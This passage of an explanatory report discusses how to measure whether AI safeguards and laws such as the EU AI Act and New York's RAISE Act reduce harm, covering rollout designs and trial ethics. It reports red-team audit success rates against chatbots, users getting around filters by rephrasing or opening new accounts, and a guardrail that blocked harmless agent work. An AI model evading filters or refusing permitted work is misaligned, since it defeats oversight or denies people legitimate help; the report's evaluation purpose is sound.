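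Even if the study had coded every record correctly, it could not have shown what the AI Act achieves. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, so the companies did not yet have to meet the duty that the study checked. Every record describes a failure, so the data exclude systems in which monitoring prevented one. An analyst would need to list systems with and without monitoring before any incidents occurred, then count the harms in each group. The people recording whether each system had monitoring should not know how any incident was discovered.

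### What the laws require, and from when

Laws seem to offer better comparisons, because a parliament chooses where they apply, what size of company they cover and when they take effect. The main candidate laws have changed several times.

| Law | Whom it covers | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of these models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and similar uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
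| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | Systems such as AI in surgical robots | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 |

The EU dates come from Modulos, which sells AI compliance software. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same new dates for high-risk systems. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

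As of early December 2026, nobody could yet have measured the effect of New York's duties or the EU's high-risk duties once in force. California's law has been in force for less than a year. All three rely heavily on developers' own testing. New York requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, which is weaker than requiring an independent audit. A proposed second version would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). California went further in 2026 with new laws that set standards for independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The governor's office calls them the first in the country.

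### Places with and without a duty

The obvious comparison is between people in New York, which has the RAISE Act, and people in a state without such a law, such as New Jersey. The act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company is based. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's law also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU. An analyst should therefore classify a model by where people use it rather than where its developer is based.

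A difference-in-differences comparison of New York and New Jersey can miss the law's benefit because people in both states use the same models. If a test leads a developer to fix a fault before release, everyone gets the repaired model, so the law reduces harm in both states. The same problem arises when a rival copies a safeguard.

An analyst can check whether a product differs between places by comparing its release dates, default settings and usage restrictions. Some developers vary these, as OpenAI did when it scheduled age prediction later for the EU. If a company responds to a law by withholding a product, harm per user may not change, while total harm from the product falls because nobody there uses it. The analyst would then have to include harm from whatever those people used instead.

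New York is also a poor test because the same developers already face a similar law in California. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's final text closely follows California's after pressure from the technology industry. At best, a comparison around January 2027 could estimate what a second, similar law adds to the first. With Illinois, three states have passed such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Each additional state law provides less information if companies adopt one policy for the whole country.

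Comparing companies in different places works better when they build and use their systems locally. An Austrian bank that scores only Austrian borrowers will come under the EU's high-risk rules in December 2027, but a Swiss bank that scores only Swiss borrowers will not. An analyst could match such banks on size, type of loan and earlier error rates. The comparison would require the Swiss banks to record wrongful refusals in the same way as the Austrian banks, which no EU law obliges them to do. It would also fail if both banks bought their software from the same supplier, since the supplier might improve it for all its customers.

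### Companies on either side of a threshold

A threshold in a law suggests regression discontinuity, the comparison of units just above and just below a cutoff that came up earlier for age prediction. Companies with $490 million and $510 million in revenue are probably much alike, but only the second would have the extra duties. If $X$ is revenue, $c$ the threshold and $Y$ the rate of harm, the effect at the threshold is

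$$\tau_c=\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]$$

The first term is the rate of harm for companies with revenue just above the threshold, and the second is the rate for those just below it. The analyst estimates each by fitting a line to the companies on that side and extending it to the threshold. The method assumes that without the law, harm would have changed smoothly with revenue across the threshold.

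Here is an invented example in which larger companies cause less harm because they employ more safety staff.

| Revenue | $300m | $400m | Threshold at $500m | $600m | $700m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per million conversations | 60 | 56 | 52 from below, 44 from above | 40 | 36 |

The two companies above the threshold average 38 harms, 20 fewer than the average of 58 for the two below it. On both sides, harm falls by 4 for every extra $100 million. Extending each side's trend to the threshold gives 52 harms from below and 44 from above, so the law's effect is 8 fewer harms. The other 12 reflect the difference in company size.

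This would be a strong design if there were hundreds of companies near the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues describe the developers covered by California's and New York's laws as only "a handful", and the best-known ones are far from the threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in more than $500 million in a day. New York will publish a list of the large developers that register, but the Act doesn't provide for a list of those just below the threshold. A company just below it would be a useful comparison only if it had also trained a frontier model, which the Act defines as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies can afford this while having little revenue, even counting their affiliates.

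Suppose an analyst nevertheless finds three such companies on each side of the line. The strongest possible result is that all three above the line cause less harm than all three below it. Six companies can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the law does nothing, this result has a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. That barely reaches the usual 5% level in a one-sided test.

New York's revenue threshold also applies to only some of the duties. Any developer of a frontier model must report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. A comparison at the threshold would therefore estimate the effect of the framework and assessments. Companies on both sides must report incidents, which helps the comparison, but only the large ones can be fined for failing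 to report, so smaller companies may report less. Recorded incidents could then jump at the threshold even if actual harm stayed the same.

Companies may also try to stay below a threshold. If many do, the companies just below it will include those that most wanted to avoid the duties, and these may be less careful than the companies just above it. Analysts check for this by looking for an unusual number of companies just below the threshold, but with only a handful of companies, they couldn't tell whether the number was unusual.

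The revenue threshold is probably hard to avoid. The Act adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so splitting a business in two would not help. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at the threshold, and few companies would turn away customers to escape that risk. The computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer could end a training run 5% early and lose little performance. Lawmakers can also move a threshold. New York's original text defined large developers by the cost of their computing, but according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the governor and legislative leaders agreed to switch to revenue before the law took effect. By then, a company might already have changed its behaviour to avoid the original threshold.

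The EU's threshold is a tenth of New York's. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. More models will be near this threshold, but several may come from the same developer, and a developer with one model above the threshold may apply the same testing to its models below it. Newer training methods produce better models with the same amount of computing, so models near the threshold in different years may have very different capabilities.

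### Dates on which duties begin

Researchers can compare each company covered by a law before and after the law takes effect. The comparison fails if companies act early, and they usually know about a law long in advance. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, more than a year before its requirements take effect. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* describes the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the EU law's main obligations early.

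In an invented example, companies that expect a new duty improve their testing as soon as the law passes.

| Harms per million conversations | Before the law passes | Between passage and start | After the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the duty | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Comparison companies | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The estimated effect is −5 with the middle period as the baseline and −20 with the first period as the baseline. The −20 estimate is right if the companies made the early improvement because of the law, but −5 is closer if a lawsuit prompted it. Reporting both estimates is sensible unless company documents show why the companies made the improvement.

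Moving the baseline back would require an analyst of New York's law to use data from before December 2025, and preferably from before California passed SB 53 that autumn. Developers have replaced most of their AI models since then, so the analyst would be comparing different models as well as different laws.

Enforcement may matter more than the Act's official start date. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). If companies do little until the first fine, harm may not change in January 2027, and an analyst who stops measuring after a few months would wrongly conclude that the law has no effect.

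The EU's postponement is more useful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. These reasons have little to do with how much harm any system was about to cause, so the new date is less suspect than one chosen in response to a scandal. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the stand-alone high-risk duties were due to start, and many companies had presumably prepared by then.

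The legal duty had not begun by 2 August 2026, so that date is a natural false start date for a placebo check. If harm from high-risk systems fell around then compared with similar systems elsewhere, the duty itself cannot be the cause, but companies' preparations for it could be. An analyst could test this by comparing companies that had finished preparing with those that had not, though the early ones may also have been better run.

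The testing and audit requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027, eight months before they apply to systems inside products. The systems inside products could in principle serve as a comparison group during that time, but a surgical robot is a poor match for software that sorts job applications, and eight months may be too short for anyone to find and correct a fault.

The exemption for older systems may allow a better comparison. According to Modulos, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities have a separate deadline. An analyst could compare hiring systems that went on sale shortly before 2 December 2027 with similar ones that went on sale shortly after. This is a regression discontinuity design that uses launch date instead of revenue, and there could be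 far more hiring systems to compare than frontier developers.

Companies can respond to this date too. A supplier may rush a product out in November, before its tests are complete, which would make the older group more harmful and the law look more effective than it is. A supplier may also avoid improving an exempt product, because a major redesign would bring it under the rules. If 20 hiring systems normally go on sale each month, but 60 do in November 2027 and five in December, the rush will be easy to see. The analyst could then leave out the months around the date and compare launches from spring 2027 with launches from summer 2028. The wider gap would make it harder to separate the law's effect from a year of progress in AI.

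## Planning a rollout so that its effect can be measured

Analysts usually look for a comparison group after a safeguard has launched, so they depend on matching, which can fail even when the groups look alike. A developer or regulator that plans ahead can create a better comparison group. The four options below are ordered from strongest to weakest.

### Random assignment of accounts

The developer randomly chooses which accounts get the safeguard, which removes selection bias on average. The difference in harm between the two groups then estimates the average effect of giving accounts the safeguard. Because the analyst doesn't need harm counts from before the rollout, detecting a halving of harm takes about 74 harms in total, instead of 287 with a before-after-control-impact (BACI) design.

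*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each compared 50,000 members who had a filter with 50,000 who did not. In the 2022 trial, the filter could hide a comment only after someone had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the 2023–2024 trial, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial detected a change in how often members visited or how much offensive content they wrote.

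The finding about what members wrote is weaker than the size of the trials suggests. Grüning and Katsaros calculated that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, members wrote an average of 0.002 offensive comments each, with a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the smallest change the trial could reliably detect was about 0.001, or half the average. If the filter had prevented a third of these comments, the trial might well have missed the effect.

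Members of the two groups could also talk to each other. If the filter made some people politer, their unfiltered neighbours may have become politer too, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning whole neighbourhoods to one group or the other would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

Attackers can also exploit a trial, as *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) warns. Someone whose requests are blocked could open new accounts until one is assigned to the unfiltered group. The analyst would then count the displaced harm twice, as in the earlier example of two chatbots. Developers can limit this by assigning people instead of accounts to groups, where they can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

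*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials of how access to AI affects people. Much of the advice also applies to trials of safeguards. Researchers should register the plan publicly, keep the model version fixed and compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, even if some people don't comply. Suppose a filter halves harm, but 20% of the people who get it turn it off. If everyone is equally at risk, harm in the group falls by 40%, which is the effect of offering the filter. In practice, excluding the people who turned it off would probably remove the riskiest users and make the filter look better than it is.

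The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, though they allow a looser one for very large registered trials. With the stricter threshold, detecting a halving of harms requires about 83 harms in the untreated group instead of 49. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines as a whole improves research.

A developer can randomize encouragement to use an optional safeguard. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the UK government, includes this design. In an invented example, a company invites a random half of parents to turn on parental controls. Of the invited families, 30% do so, compared with 10% of the others, and harm is 2 per 10,000 lower among the invited families. The invitation changes what 20% of families do, so the controls prevent 2/0.2 = 10 harms per 10,000 among those families.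 This assumes that the invitation has no other effect, such as prompting a conversation at home.

### A random order of countries or customers

Some developers have to launch a safeguard country by country, or customer by customer among the companies that build on their models. They can randomize the order and use the countries or customers still waiting as the comparison group. This estimates the effect only until all of them have the safeguard.

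With only a few countries, the lottery may produce unequal groups, and even the clearest possible result is only modest evidence. If four of eight countries get the safeguard early, there are 70 ways to choose them. A useless safeguard would have a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of being followed by larger falls in harm in all four early countries than in any late one. If even one late country has a larger fall than an early one, the chance of a result at least that strong is 2.9% or more, which is above the usual limit of 2.5% in each direction.

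The developer can also reduce noise by pairing similar units and tossing a coin to decide which unit in each pair gets the safeguard. With eight countries, however, the four coin tosses have only 16 possible outcomes, so a safeguard with no effect would still have a 6% chance of appearing to work in all four pairs. Pairing works better with hundreds of business customers.

The design fails if managers change the rollout order, for instance by moving a country earlier after a scandal there. Analysts should then treat each country as if it had kept its original place, which gives a smaller but unbiased estimate of the effect of the planned difference in timing.

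Regulators with too few inspectors can use the same method. An agency that can audit only 40 of 200 companies a year can draw lots to decide which go first. Comparing the audited companies with those still waiting estimates the effect of having been audited. It misses any deterrent effect of expecting an audit, because the waiting companies know their turn is coming.

### A small group that waits

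A developer that wants to launch almost everywhere at once can leave the safeguard off for a small share of accounts, called a holdout, for a fixed time. The developer should choose the holdout at random, but harms will accumulate slowly in such a small group. The table shows what it takes to detect the effect of a filter that halves harm, again with an 80% chance of success.

| Share of accounts that wait | Harms needed among them | Harms the filter would have prevented there | Total use needed, compared with an even split |
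|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | about 25 | 1 × |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 2 × |
| 1% | 17 | about 8 | 17 × |

Reducing the holdout from 50% of accounts to 10% avoids about 15 harms and only doubles the amount of use the trial needs. Reducing it further to 1% avoids only one or two more harms and makes the trial far longer, so a holdout of around 10% seems a sensible compromise for a common harm.

Holdout groups often stop being random. Managers may move important customers out of the group early, or fill it with customers who asked to wait because the filter would disrupt their work. The analyst then has to go back to matching protected customers with similar unprotected ones.

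### A chosen rollout with a registered plan

A developer that insists on choosing who gets the safeguard can still commit to how it will judge the result by publishing a dated plan before the launch. The plan names the outcome, the comparison units, the matching rule, the dates and the reasons for excluding data. If the parallel trends assumption holds, the analysis estimates the safeguard's effect on the treated units. Publishing the plan first prevents the developer from running 60 analyses and reporting only the most favorable one, but it does not make the groups more alike.

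Registration also makes failed predictions harder to hide. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), for example, researchers at OpenAI registered three hypotheses about a method for forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. One was that the forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change. The researchers reported that the data did not support this hypothesis. Their commitment was imperfect because they updated the method after the model's release, though before they looked at the results they were predicting.

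Exclusion rules should also be set before anyone reads the data, so that the results cannot influence what is left out. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which describes the launch of an automatic fault detector for an AI agent, used rules fixed in advance to exclude or disclose two unusual days, including one when the host computer was shut down.

### Running the same request with the safeguard on and off

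Unlike a conservation scientist, an AI developer can observe the counterfactual for a single answer by running the same request with a filter on and with it off, then comparing the answers. Some of the difference may come from randomness in what models write.

*AgentGuard* (2026) compares runs of a coding agent with and without a guardrail. Among 300 runs, reviewers found that the guardrail had prevented unsafe behaviour in 129 and introduced it in 7. It had also stopped the agent from finishing some harmless work in 55. Agents vary from run to run, but if the guardrail had no effect, unsafe behaviour should appear about as often as it disappears. That holds only if the researchers did not choose tasks because the unprotected agent had misbehaved on them, since the agent would tend to behave better on those tasks the next time even without the guardrail.

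A filter can also run in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic ran a filter this way on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. This is a good estimate of how often the filter would interrupt people, but someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests to find out how many of the refusals would be correct.

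Shadow mode can also keep a better detector from distorting the comparison. The developer runs the new detector silently on both groups, starting some weeks before the launch, so that detection improves in both at the same time.

Williams and colleagues used a related method, in which they cut off real conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of a fault per 100,000, when the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, apparently because the test setup differed from the real product. A developer could replay conversations with only the filter changed, which would avoid mixing its effect with that of a new model.

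All these tests measure only whether the AI answers a request, but people who are refused can rephrase it or try another product. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of dangerous requests, which is the figure an on-off test would give. If everyone it blocks rephrases until they have tried three times, and each attempt has the same chance of being blocked, then 51% (0.8³) never get an answer from that product. If half of those people get one from another product, the filter has stopped only about 26% of people from getting an answer.

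*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test that replaced one worrying reply to a user in distress with a safer one and regenerated the rest of the conversation. The chatbot's replies remained safer for the next five turns. But a program simulated the user, and a real person might have closed the app. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit after a mass ban, which no test of individual posts could have measured.

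### Comparing apps with the models behind them

Outsiders can't switch off a company's filter, so they look for a version of the product with fewer protections. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) compared chatbot apps with the interfaces (APIs) offered to software developers, which usually have fewer safeguards. An attacking AI model had up to 20 turns to get harmful content, such as self-harm methods or plans for an attack, from each system.

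| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

The 24-point difference may not be due to ChatGPT's app safeguards, because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the auditors tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one. Steel and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. They also reached the APIs through an intermediary company, which may have affected the results.

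The same attack was tried up to three times for each combination of product, access route, language and harmful goal, and in 27% of the combinations it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Comparing one attempt with the safeguard on to one with it off therefore gives weak evidence, and developers should repeat each request several times in both conditions.

The audit also shows that a model update can produce changes that look like the effect of a safeguard. When Google replaced one Gemini model with another, the overall attack success rate rose only from 58% to 62%. But the number of successful attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while the number seeking bullying messages rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. A developer that launches a filter together with a new model can separate their effects by testing the old and new models both with and without the filter.

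Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, and the later ones show whether it refuses. With only the later results, a reader can't tell a well-protected model from one that knows too little to be dangerous.

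In Bowen and colleagues' examples, which used models from 2024, GPT-4o answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly and complied with 50% of dangerous requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45% correctly and complied with fewer than 15%. To measure the effect of a model's safeguards, a company has to send the same requests to the model with and without them. Subtracting compliance from accuracy would not give that effect, because the two tests measure different things. Running the comparison is easy if the safeguard is a separate filter. It is harder if the model learned to refuse in training, because the company then needs another version without that training.

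### Randomizing within an agent's task

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and a safeguard at one step changes the steps that follow. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose deciding at random whether to apply a safeguard at each step where it could act. In one experiment, a customer-service agent proposed actions such as cancelling an order. Half the time, at random, a stronger model reviewed the action before it went ahead. The researchers then recorded whether the agent completed the whole task correctly.

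This design can show where reviews are worthwhile. For one agent, reviewing all lookup requests had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped. The researchers also estimated the benefit of nine review policies from one set of 2,280 randomized runs, and separate tests of each policy gave broadly similar results.

Estimating the effect of one review while later reviews stay random requires few assumptions beyond random assignment. Predicting the effect of a whole policy also requires a correct statistical model of how the effects vary. Both estimates assume that runs do not affect one another, which would be false if two agents edited the same files. So far the evidence comes from small models on standard tests with simulated customers.

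### When withholding a safeguard is acceptable

The main objection to these trials is that they leave some people without protection. The harm may also fall on someone who never agreed to take part, such as a woman whose photo another user alters. The Nextdoor trials show how easily consent can be overlooked. As far as the published account shows, nobody told the people affected that either filter was part of an experiment, and Yale University's ethics board approved both studies only after the trials had started.

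One reply is that nobody yet knows whether the safeguard helps. The guardrail in *AgentGuard* introduced unsafe behaviour in a few runs, and *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that repeating a refusal word for word led users to escalate or stop. This reply weakens as evidence accumulates, and a company can't keep giving it for a filter that has already worked elsewhere.

Limited capacity is a stronger justification for a lottery. If a company has enough staff to review conversations from only a tenth of its at-risk users, a lottery leaves no more people unprotected than any other way of choosing them. The company might do more good by giving the places to those in greatest danger, and it can still do so if it draws lots only among people with similar needs.

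Delaying a safeguard for the control group is easier to defend than withholding it entirely. If a launch will take eight weeks for technical reasons, randomizing the order adds no waiting time overall. Extending the launch to six months for the study does add waiting time, and an ethics committee should judge whether the knowledge gained justifies the delay. The 2026 guidelines also recommend offering the control group access afterwards.

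Stopping rules limit harm by ending the trial early if the safeguard proves to work well or to be harmful. The developer should set them in advance, because repeated checking makes false positives more likely. An analyst who checks the results ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will wrongly conclude that a useless safeguard has an effect about 19% of the time. The usual solution is a stricter threshold at each check. An independent committee should apply the rules, since the developer may want the trial to continue or end for commercial reasons.

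No holdout is defensible for safeguards against sexual images of children, sexual deepfakes of real people or serious help with weapons capable of mass killing. One failure can do severe and irreversible harm to people who did not consent. Developers would also learn almost nothing about the final harm from a trial of the weapons safeguards, because such disasters are too rare. Withholding basic crisis help from someone who may be about to attempt suicide is also indefensible. A developer can still compare two versions of that help if both meet the accepted standard of care.

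Shadow mode does not solve this problem, because a filter that only records dangerous requests lets them through. A developer can run a new filter in shadow mode behind an existing one that still blocks, or test it in a closed system on requests written by its own staff. Even closed tests have legal limits, which led Steel and colleagues to leave child sexual abuse material out of their audit.

Small voluntary trials avoid many of these problems but can't measure rare harms. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested on-screen warnings about AI risks with 45 chatbot users. That is enough people to learn whether users find the warnings useful, but far too few to learn whether the warnings prevent injuries.

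### What to record

Whatever design it chooses, a developer should start keeping these records before the launch:

- **Dates.** When each account, customer or country was due to get the safeguard and when it actually did, along with announcements, pauses and earlier trials.
- **Versions.** The model, filter, blocking threshold and hidden instructions behind each conversation. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's release than between successive models, partly because of possible changes to these instructions.
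- **Denominators.** The number of users and conversations in each group every week, including people who later left.
- **Eligibility.** Who could have received the safeguard, the score or rule that decided it, the result of any lottery, and who opted out or got around it.
- **Simultaneous changes.** New models, prices, features and detectors, news coverage, and safeguards that rival companies introduced during the same weeks.
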